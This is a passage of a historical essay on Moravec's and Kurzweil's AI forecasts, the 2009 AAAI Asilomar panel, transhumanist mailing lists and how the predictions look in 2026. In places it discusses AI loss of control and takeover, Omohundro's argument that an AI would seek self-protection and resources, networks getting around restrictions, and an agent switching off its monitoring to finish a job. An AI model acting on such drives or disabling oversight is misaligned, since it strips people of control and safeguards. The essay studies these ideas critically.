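Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, rejected the forecast in his reply to Joy. Faster chips and machines would not necessarily get smarter, he wrote, "let alone lead to self-replication" (Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*). This was the software objection again, used to dismiss a danger as well as a date. It can support only part of that conclusion because, as Yudkowsky later told Aaronson, not knowing how to build AI doesn't show that it is far away. Dertouzos added that people couldn't judge in advance which inventions to forgo,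 since they still couldn't say whether cars had been good or bad on balance. That is true of cars, but people can learn from the harm cars do and change the rules, which they could not do after an invention that killed everyone.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eight years later, a panel of leading AI researchers also linked the forecasts to danger. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, commissioned the study in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil took part. The AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", which suggests that its leaders expected some of the anxieties to be myths.

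After several months of discussion by email and phone, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) pointed out that the two situations were very different. The biologists had faced an urgent problem and recently halted some of their experiments. AI's progress had been "relatively graceful", and its own researchers were open about finding the pace a little disappointing.

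The chairs' interim report contains the clearest statement of how the field's leaders saw people like Kurzweil. The chairs wrote that the panel "was overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". Its members doubted that there would be a singularity, a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems, or an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers.

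Horvitz and Selman divided the radical views into utopias and catastrophes. They named Kurzweil as the best example of the utopians, and traced the fear of catastrophe to popular novels and films about robots that escape control. They did not mention Moravec, who fitted neither group because he was a roboticist who expected people to lose control and looked forward to it. Leaving him out made the fear of losing control look like something only laypeople and novelists took seriously.

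The panel gave varied advice. One of its three groups recommended telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems. It also thought more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable. Some members also wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion properly, so they could work out how likely it was and what the risks were.

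These recommendations are hard to reconcile. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, it was too early to reassure the public that one was unlikely. The interim report gives hardly any reasons for the scientists' comfort beyond the field's slow progress. Slow progress up to 2009 was decent evidence that superhuman machines would not arrive in the next few years, but not that they would be safe when they did.

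The other two groups dealt with nearer-term problems. The first warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims, and wanted researchers to prepare before anyone tried it. It also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and goals. The second asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did costly and unforeseen damage, and how people would be affected by living with machines that seemed to care about them but felt nothing.

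*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a much longer project, which reviews AI's effects on society at regular intervals, and traces it back to the panel. Some panelists thought that non-experts had come to see the subject as urgent, and the chairs gave Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it as their example. So his book helped a little to get AI researchers to discuss the long-term dangers, even if most of them concluded that he was wrong.

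In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that warnings about risk had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist". Since then, a good fraction of AI researchers had come to see human-level AI as approaching, and he thought the main reason was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. He credited Moravec with the "hardware hypothesis" and treated the success of neural networks as support for it, because their main ideas dated from the 1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data.

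Selman now wanted safeguards in AI systems. Some would be mathematically provable limits on behavior. Others would be separate AI modules that "watch" a running system, an idea similar to Moravec's police clauses. He still saw no consensus among researchers about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could physically contain their experiments and ban a few of them, but he thought it would be much harder to restrict existing technologies such as face recognition.

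### A textbook and some unreturned calls

The third edition (2010) of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook, considers whether success in AI might mean the end of the human race. Russell and Norvig contrast Vinge, who feared the singularity, with Moravec, who encouraged people to give their robot children every advantage. They remark drily that this presents a challenge to most moral theorists, who think that preserving the human species is a good thing. They name Kurzweil as the most visible advocate of the singularity and note that he acknowledged its dangers too. They doubted the forecast because other technologies had eventually stopped growing exponentially, but they kept the ethical question separate from the predicted date, which the AAAI panel had mostly failed to do.

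In 2014, four well-known roboticists declined to speak to a journalist about the popular idea of a robot takeover. A fifth, who was not named, said people in the field feared that discussing it publicly could hurt their credibility and thought others had already explained the topic well enough (Business Insider's *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse*). Those who spoke on the record included the editor of a robotics business publication, who wanted limits on future robots, and the head of a trade group, who expected no war with machines but worried about economic and ethical changes.

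This is direct testimony that at least one roboticist thought the subject was bad for a person's reputation. But the evidence is thin, since the four who declined gave no reasons, and a sensible researcher might refuse to comment on the *Terminator* films just because the article would probably be silly.

### Did the label discredit the warnings?

AI researchers may have ignored the danger because futurists had described it. Someone who associates an idea with *Terminator* and vitamin supplements will probably give it less time than it deserves. The panel's phrase about "futurists and science-fiction authors", the anonymous roboticist's remark, and Selman's memory that the warnings came from outsiders all support this explanation.

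Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil wrote mainly to warn people. Kurzweil discussed the dangers at length to argue that people should keep developing the technology despite them. In *Robot*, Moravec wrote that machines were likely to end the human race, welcomed that outcome, and argued that people should help the machines. The panel had classed Kurzweil's views as utopian, so it could hardly have rejected these books as warnings.

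The panel also doubted the intelligence explosion, an idea with a more respectable origin. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing during World War II, proposed it in 1965. The panel might have been less skeptical of Good's idea if it had been reacting mainly to the reputations of Moravec and Kurzweil, though by 2009 many people had come across the idea through Kurzweil.

Most researchers seem to have set the danger aside because they thought the machines were far off, and to have returned to it when they changed their minds. Journalists were still calling Kurzweil a futurist in 2014, but by then many researchers had begun to worry because machine perception had improved. If the label had been the main obstacle, better perception would not have made so much difference. The label probably did make the subject easier to put off and more embarrassing to bring up.

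Even if the researchers were right to doubt the dates, putting off the problem of how to control superhuman machines left less time to solve it, and nobody knew how much time that would take. In the meantime, most of the people working on the problem were outside the AI laboratories.

### From mailing lists to companies

Some of Moravec's readers met on the Extropians list, an email discussion group for transhumanists. In April 1997 a subscriber forwarded *Moravec's Mind Age* (Easton, 1997), a review of Moravec's manuscript *Mind Age*, which the publisher Bantam had dropped. Easton had written the review for *Analog* and then shelved it. When *Robot* came out the next year, GBurch1 told the list in *Moravec's "Robot"* (1998) that the book repeated the ideas of *Mind Children* with more detail on the four generations of robots, and that the physics at the end seemed out of place.

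Huxiu reports that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson used early mailing lists to discuss questions Moravec had raised: whether machines could repeatedly improve themselves, how fast this would happen, and whether anyone could speed it up. The surviving messages confirm that they argued about superhuman machines, though often starting from Vinge's ideas. In September 1998, members of one list spent two weeks discussing Vinge's singularity. In a message included in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Hal Finney questions the popular comparison that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to insects.

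That August, Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) had defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains "in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. It left open how such an intellect would work and whether it would be conscious. The definition was a small but useful step because it let people ask what such a machine would do without first settling Searle's question of whether it had a mind, which had been a major focus of the book reviews.

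Yudkowsky, who later warned about AI, began as an enthusiast. In December 1998, when he was nineteen, someone on the list wrote that people would want to make sure the machines were kind to humans and let them upload. Yudkowsky replied, "No, we would NOT want to make sure of that. It would be immoral." He wanted a machine that would reason its way to the correct morality by itself, and he thought building in human preferences would corrupt it. Bostrom (1998) agreed that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by "good" and "right", but thought its builders still had to give it a moral system to follow.

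Bostrom makes a strong point that a machine can understand perfectly well what people value and have no inclination to act on it, much as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it. In 1998 Yudkowsky was closer to Moravec, since both were willing to let superior machines decide what should become of humanity. Yudkowsky later adopted a view similar to Bostrom's and made it the center of his work.

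Members of this small group later worked at research institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), an exchange about how suddenly a self-improving AI might overtake everyone else. Yudkowsky was a research fellow there at the time. Hanson was an economics professor at George Mason University and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford. So the subject reached universities through philosophy and economics instead of computer science.

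How these ideas reached companies is harder to trace. Huxiu's article says that this circle passed its expectations on to Silicon Valley, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, but gives no details. The link is clearer for Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he came to expect human-level AI by about 2028 after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001. In a 2011 interview for the website LessWrong, when he was already working to build such AI at DeepMind, he ranked AI as the greatest risk to humanity this century, a much darker view than Kurzweil's.

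### Succession in 2026

By 2026 some people in the industry were talking about the end of ordinary human life as calmly as Moravec had. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026), a Guardian story of May 31, describes a Silicon Valley dinner party where all the guests worked in AI. The host told them they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because people could now upload their minds instead. Spinney's source, a European researcher who was there, paraphrased the speech, so the host may have put it less bluntly.

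The headline uses Moravec's phrase, but the host's promise is closer to Kurzweil's, because Moravec did not expect uploaded people to stay human for long.

Others expect to lose control without being pleased about it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who thought a superintelligence would end up ruling people permanently, and that with luck it would be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he could see no alternative, and he feared most that everyone might die. He was helping to build the technology and, like Moravec, thought nobody could stop its arrival. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote this and had already found that such views were not unusual, but a few weeks of conversation can't show how common they are across the industry.

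Moravec has given up part of the plan. According to Huxiu, he had assumed when he wrote his books that people would decide every detail of the machines' motives and program them in directly. Neural networks get their tendencies from training instead. Moravec told his interviewer that controlling these networks will not work very well, as shown by the ways they already get around restrictions, and that people will have to make way for them in any case.

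This removes the basis for his 1993 safeguards, which all relied on a simple module that people could write and correct. It also weakens his reason for expecting the machines to look after humans, because he had counted on people programming them to want to. Networks trained on human writing may inherit more of human culture than the robots he imagined, but if Bostrom is right, knowing what people value would not make the networks act on those values.

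## How the forecasts and the objections stand in 2026

Moravec no longer expects people to control the machines, but he stands by his timing. His forecasts of computer prices have held up well. Kurzweil's were too optimistic, although his prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 looks much better than most of his critics expected.

### Computing per dollar

In 1988 Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010. He later noted that Virginia Tech passed that speed in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

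His forecast for cheap computers can be checked against his estimate, quoted in a Foresight Institute essay, that a personal computer of 2008 roughly matched a tenth of a gram of brain. A whole brain weighs about 1,500 grams, so computers still had to become about 15,000 times as powerful, which takes nearly 14 doublings. They would match a whole brain in 2022 if their power doubled every year, in 2029 if it doubled every eighteen months, and in 2036 if it doubled every two years.

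Seven years later, Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, compared actual prices with Moravec's chart. A billion floating-point operations per second (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) cost about $3, while the chart implied about $1. She considered this a good match. The threefold difference is less than two doublings on a chart that covers a century.

Today the cheapest computing comes from graphics cards, which perform thousands of simple operations at once. Nvidia launched its RTX 5080 card in January 2025 at $999 and rates it at about 56 trillion ordinary floating-point operations per second. It advertises about 1,800 trillion for four-bit arithmetic, which is much cruder but which trained neural networks can run on. Both figures are peak speeds, and the price excludes the rest of the computer, but these caveats matter little because the forecasts differ by factors of hundreds.

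| Forecast | Operations per second for $1,000 | Due | The 2025 card, ordinary arithmetic | The 2025 card, four-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | by 2030 | 5.6 times the target | 180 times the target |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | before 2030 | about half | 18 times the target |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2×10^16 | about 2020 | 1/360 | 1/11 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 2020 to 2025 | 1/180 | about 1/6 |

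Moravec's 1988 forecast came true early. In 2004 he remembered the price as $10,000, which would mean it came true even earlier. Gwern calls the forecast "remarkably accurate", which seems fair. Moravec's 1998 forecast is about on schedule. With the conversion Grace used, about 2.3 instructions per floating-point operation, the card reaches 130 million MIPS, above his target of 100 million. If one operation counts as one instruction, the card reaches only half the target.

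Kurzweil's 1999 forecast missed by a wide margin. The four-bit column is the more lenient test of it, and probably the fairer one, because he was counting simple calculations at neural connections. Even on that test, a card sold five years after his date falls short by a factor of 11. Inflation has roughly halved the value of $1,000 since 1999, but that explains only a factor of about two.

Kurzweil's main mistake was to expect computers to improve at an accelerating rate. His formula put the doubling time for computation per dollar at 1.2 years in 2000 and falling. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti cost $699 in 2017 and performed about 11 trillion operations per second. The 2025 card does only about three and a half times as much ordinary arithmetic per dollar, which means a doubling time of more than four years. Two cards give only a crude trend. Four-bit performance improved much more because Nvidia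 added special circuits for low-precision work, but designers can't keep cutting the number of bits.

This also weakens Kurzweil's standard defense against critics of his brain estimate. He used to say that a thousandfold error would delay his forecast by about nine years. At one doubling every four years, the delay would be about forty years. His threshold for the singularity, $1,000 computers that perform 10^26 calculations per second, is about 41 doublings beyond the 2025 card's ordinary speed. Even at one doubling a year, computers would not reach it until about 2066.

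Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, asked whether Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. For example, a meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years, or the ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution. They concluded that a law fixing the pace of all evolution and technology was almost certainly wrong, and they could find no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed it. They had more confidence in exponential trends in computing, because it is hard to imagine the previous fifty years of technological civilization without them. The computing trend has continued since then, but without the acceleration that Kurzweil's law describes.

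### Kurzweil's marks for 2009 and 2019

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* also lists many predictions for particular years. Armstrong and colleagues divided the list for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who made 531 judgments. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers rated 27 percent true, 15 percent weakly true, 14 percent weakly false and 32 percent false, and could not classify the rest.

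Armstrong and colleagues were impressed by the score of 42 percent because many of the predictions were specific. One was that people would harvest unused computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Guessing would not produce a score of 42 percent on claims that specific. A second group of volunteers judged the predictions more harshly, rating 57 percent false or weakly false, but that test was less rigorous.

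Kurzweil scored his own predictions 102 out of 108, and IEEE Spectrum reported that he marked 89 of them "entirely correct". He had divided the list differently, but that can hardly explain the difference between 94 percent and 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that people should trust his model of exponential trends more than his judgment, because someone who marks himself so generously isn't learning from his mistakes.

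Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. In the follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), volunteers judged more than half of them strongly wrong. The follow-up also raised the possibility that he was right but about a decade early. That fits some of the predictions. For example, he expected people in 2019 to be starting relationships with automated personalities, as companions and teachers, which was rare then but is common now. Being early doesn't excuse him, because he gave dates, and an investor who acted on them would have lost money. We also can't add ten years to all his forecasts, since the one for 2029 seems to be running less than ten years late.

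### What AI can do, and what robots can't

In December 2026 AI models can talk fluently about almost anything. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 now looks, if anything, too late for typed conversation. Moravec, at least, thinks ChatGPT has already passed the Turing test.

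Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 AI will do everything any human can do, and that forecast is still open. In November 2026, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed two researchers who follow the question closely. Ege Erdil put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kurzweil may well be wrong about 2029, but it is now hard to dismiss the date as a fantasy, as Dewdney did in 1999.

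The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reports that robots struggle with many simple tasks, such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. The title refers to a 2019 language model that could write passable sentences but do little else. Erdil expects AIs to control robots well enough in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which implies that they can't reliably do it yet.

In 2000, Moravec predicted that a robot able to do any simple chore would be on sale by about 2010, and one that learned like a mouse by about 2020. The first is at least sixteen years late. Robot vacuum cleaners also took longer than he hoped. iRobot sold millions of cheap ones, but Moravec told an interviewer in 2026 that his latest, a Roborock, is the first to do what he had expected in the 1980s (Huxiu).

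Moravec had good reason to expect the delay. In his 1998 paper, he compared human abilities to a landscape and computers to a rising flood. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and "locomotion", "hand-eye coordination" and "social interaction" were the peaks, which he expected to flood within half a century. The comparison has held up well, except that chatbots are much better at social interaction than robots are at using their hands.

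But Moravec's robot schedule had the opposite order, with machines mastering housework in the first generation and abstract reasoning only in the fourth, because he expected reasoning to rest on a robot's knowledge of the physical world. Gwern asks whether the present situation is exactly Moravec's paradox or a violation of what Moravec expected. It is both, because the paradox was right but Moravec didn't apply it to his own product plan.

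Brooks is still skeptical, and his best evidence comes from robots. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, Brooks (2019) began grading predictions he had published a year earlier, with dates running to 2050. He expected no AI with an ongoing existence like a mouse's before 2030, and no robot that seemed as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048. In a September 2025 essay on his website, he argued that humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands from video, because human dexterity depends so heavily on touch. He may be right, and publishing dates in advance is a fair way to find out. But a machine without dexterous hands can still do much of a scientist's or a programmer's work, so doubts about hands are no longer a reason to doubt most of the forecast.

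### Moravec on his own forecast

Moravec refused interviews for years. In April 2026 he let a journalist from *New York* magazine visit him in a retirement community in central Pennsylvania, largely because his wife, Ella, was willing to answer the phone. He has myasthenia gravis, which weakens the muscles, and spends most of the day in a reclining chair with an iPad. He uses it to talk to ChatGPT about nuclear power, starship designs and the progress of AI.

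The magazine published the interview in July. In Huxiu's retelling, Moravec thinks that AI is mostly on track and won't take much longer. Handley reports the stronger claim that progress is even faster than Moravec expected and that the turning point could come sooner than many people imagine. Huxiu's version is probably more reliable, because its account is much fuller and fits the hardware figures better. Moravec didn't claim much credit, saying that sometimes a person just gets lucky.

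He did admit one large mistake. He had expected engineers to build an advanced AI from custom modules, each coded for a particular ability, including some that would permit or forbid certain behavior. Neural networks instead learn their abilities from data, with very little of this design. He had dismissed Hinton's networks in the 1980s and was amazed that they could pass the Turing test almost overnight.

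Moravec's 1998 paper suggests that he is being slightly hard on himself. He wrote there that hand-crafted programs work best on a 1-MIPS computer, but that at 100 MIPS a program has so many settings that learning adjusts them better than "overburdened programmers" can. Early programs for reading print used hand-built feature detectors, while the latest ones at the time learned everything from examples. Carnegie Mellon's speech recognizer, Sphinx II, had learned from hundreds of hours of volunteers' speech. Moravec correctly expected learning to become more important as computers grew more powerful, but he didn't expect it to supply the machine's reasoning and motives as well.

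### Missing ideas

Moravec recalled in 2004 that McCarthy used to joke that human-level AI needed theoretical breakthroughs from two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy also thought, almost certainly wrongly, that the computers of his day were fast enough. Even a small language model with a billion parameters needs about two billion operations for each word it produces. A computer running a million instructions per second would take over half an hour per word, and no mainframe of the 1960s could have held the model in memory.

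But he was right that researchers lacked ideas. A supercomputer from 2026 would not have been enough for Stanford researchers to build a chatbot in 1976. They would have needed backpropagation, the method for calculating how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, which became popular only in the 1980s. They would probably also have wanted the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and most language models use. And they would have needed the internet or another source of text on that scale.

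Yet these are not the ideas that McCarthy and Holland were waiting for. Holland wanted a theory of intelligence, and there still isn't one. Hinton told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that almost everybody in the last century tried to base AI on logic, which did not work very well, although the alternative of neural networks went back to the 1950s. So part of the missing idea was already known, but most of the field, including Moravec, had rejected it. Researchers could not see how good it was until they had enough computing power to try it at scale. Moravec had argued something very similar in his raw-power essay, where he compared AI to flight and said that engineers should get the power first and then improve the wings.

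I would not call this a clean win for either side, and neither man had the whole answer.

Hofstadter gave up his doubts in 2023, when he said in a video interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he found AI terrifying. He had long thought machines that rivaled people were too far off to worry about. Now part of him expected AI to eclipse humanity in five years and another part in twenty, though he admitted that he had no way of knowing. He also wondered whether the human mind was less complex than he had supposed when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Because he had openly hoped machines would stay stupid, his reversal is impressive evidence of how far they had come, though it does little to establish when they will surpass people.

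### Software

Lanier and Thomas Ray thought software was too complex and fragile for people to write a mind. This has held up for programs that people write line by line. Nobody has written a mind that way, and large conventional programs still break. But neural networks avoided the problem by learning, as Kurzweil had told Lanier such systems would.

Kurzweil, though, had based his date for the software on progress in modeling the brain. The builders of the successful systems needed very little new neuroscience, so if his date turns out to be right, it won't be for the reason he gave.

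Lanier's objection still holds in a weaker form. The software now exists, but people understand it less well than the software he complained about. Engineers can read a hand-written program and find the faulty line, but nobody can do that with a trained network.

### Motive

Some critics thought nobody would have a motive to build machines with human-level intelligence. Kling said in 1999 that companies wanted robot arms and programs for narrow jobs. That was true only until general-purpose machines were for sale. Companies now spend enormous sums building and using them.

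Others have argued that the machines would have no motive to harm anyone. In his 2014 review of Bostrom, Searle wrote that computers have no motivation of their own. Steve Omohundro had already argued in 2008, however, that a superintelligent chess program built only to win games would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues thought he had shown that an AI could develop such drives, but not that it very probably would. They pointed out that many people have no great wish for power or self-improvement, and that an argument about intelligent agents in general should cover people too.

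People now also argue about real cases. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviewed Kaplan about what recent incidents with rogue AI agents did and didn't show. Kaplan thinks the people who predict doom are mistaken.

But the motive objection doesn't show that the machines will be safe, because a machine can be dangerous without wanting power. An agent that switched off its monitoring just to finish a job would still have removed a safeguard, and a more capable agent could do more damage in the same way.

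### Consciousness

Searle's Chinese room puts no limit on what a machine can do, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, so no achievement of 2026 can refute it. They did manage to extract three predictions from the intuitions behind it:

- Philosophical progress on the difference between handling symbols and understanding them may help people to design better AI.
- Researchers who credit simple symbol-handling programs with understanding will not succeed with that approach.
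- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does.

In 2014 they counted the first two as correct because the field had moved away from symbolic AI, and they thought it was too early to judge the third. I think they were generous about the first, since engineers left symbolic AI for something that worked better, not because philosophers had made progress. The third now looks wrong, because neural networks are loosely based on the brain but run as programs on ordinary digital chips, the kind of machine Searle said could not understand anything.

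People still disagree about whether these machines are conscious. In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins published two essays about his long conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He asked what it was like to be Claude, and it replied that it did not know for certain whether it had an inner life. After giving it the text of a novel he was writing, Dawkins decided that it was conscious and told it so. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick thought Dawkins had "gone a bit mad". Dawkins's question alluded to a famous paper by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Gleick noted that the paper was no doubt in the training data, so the chatbot's recognition of the allusion proves little.

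Gleick was partly reviewing a new book by Sherry Turkle, who wrote an essay for Kurzweil's first book in 1990. Kurzweil predicted that people would come to accept machines as conscious, whether or not they were, and Dawkins now does. Armstrong and colleagues considered this one of his safer predictions, because people have attributed feelings to trees, clouds and very simple chatbots. For the same reason, people's acceptance is not evidence that Kurzweil was right about the machines themselves.

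### Right for the wrong reasons

Moravec and Kurzweil were right that computing power was a severe limit on AI, and most of their critics underrated this. But they based their dates on how much computing power $1,000 would buy, which mattered much less than they thought.

Moravec assumed that nobody would spend millions on an artificial person while hiring a human cost so much less. Companies have since spent well over $100 million training a single model, because they can then copy it and sell it to millions of customers. Moravec had foreseen such copying in 1998, but he did not work out how it would affect his dates. If he had, he might have seen that a company would pay for human-level AI long before it could run on a cheap computer.

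Moravec's brain estimate may also have been useful for estimating how much computing it takes to train an AI, though he didn't intend it for that. A brain that performs 10^14 operations per second would perform about 10^23 in thirty years. Training GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI language model that led many researchers to build much larger ones, took about 3×10^23 operations. The figures are close partly by luck, since GPT-3 was far from human level and later models took far more. But they suggest that learning to use language at all takes roughly a human lifetime's worth of computing on Moravec's figures, which was well beyond what AI researchers could afford in the 1990s.

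Two of Moravec's errors partly canceled out. Computing got cheaper more slowly than he expected after 2000, but companies spent far more on it than he thought they would. Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware but needlessly tied the software to brain scanning, so his errors canceled in a similar way. This is a reason for caution about their forecasts for dates still to come. How much companies will spend depends on investors and governments as well as engineers, and neither man's chart of computer prices can be used to predict it.
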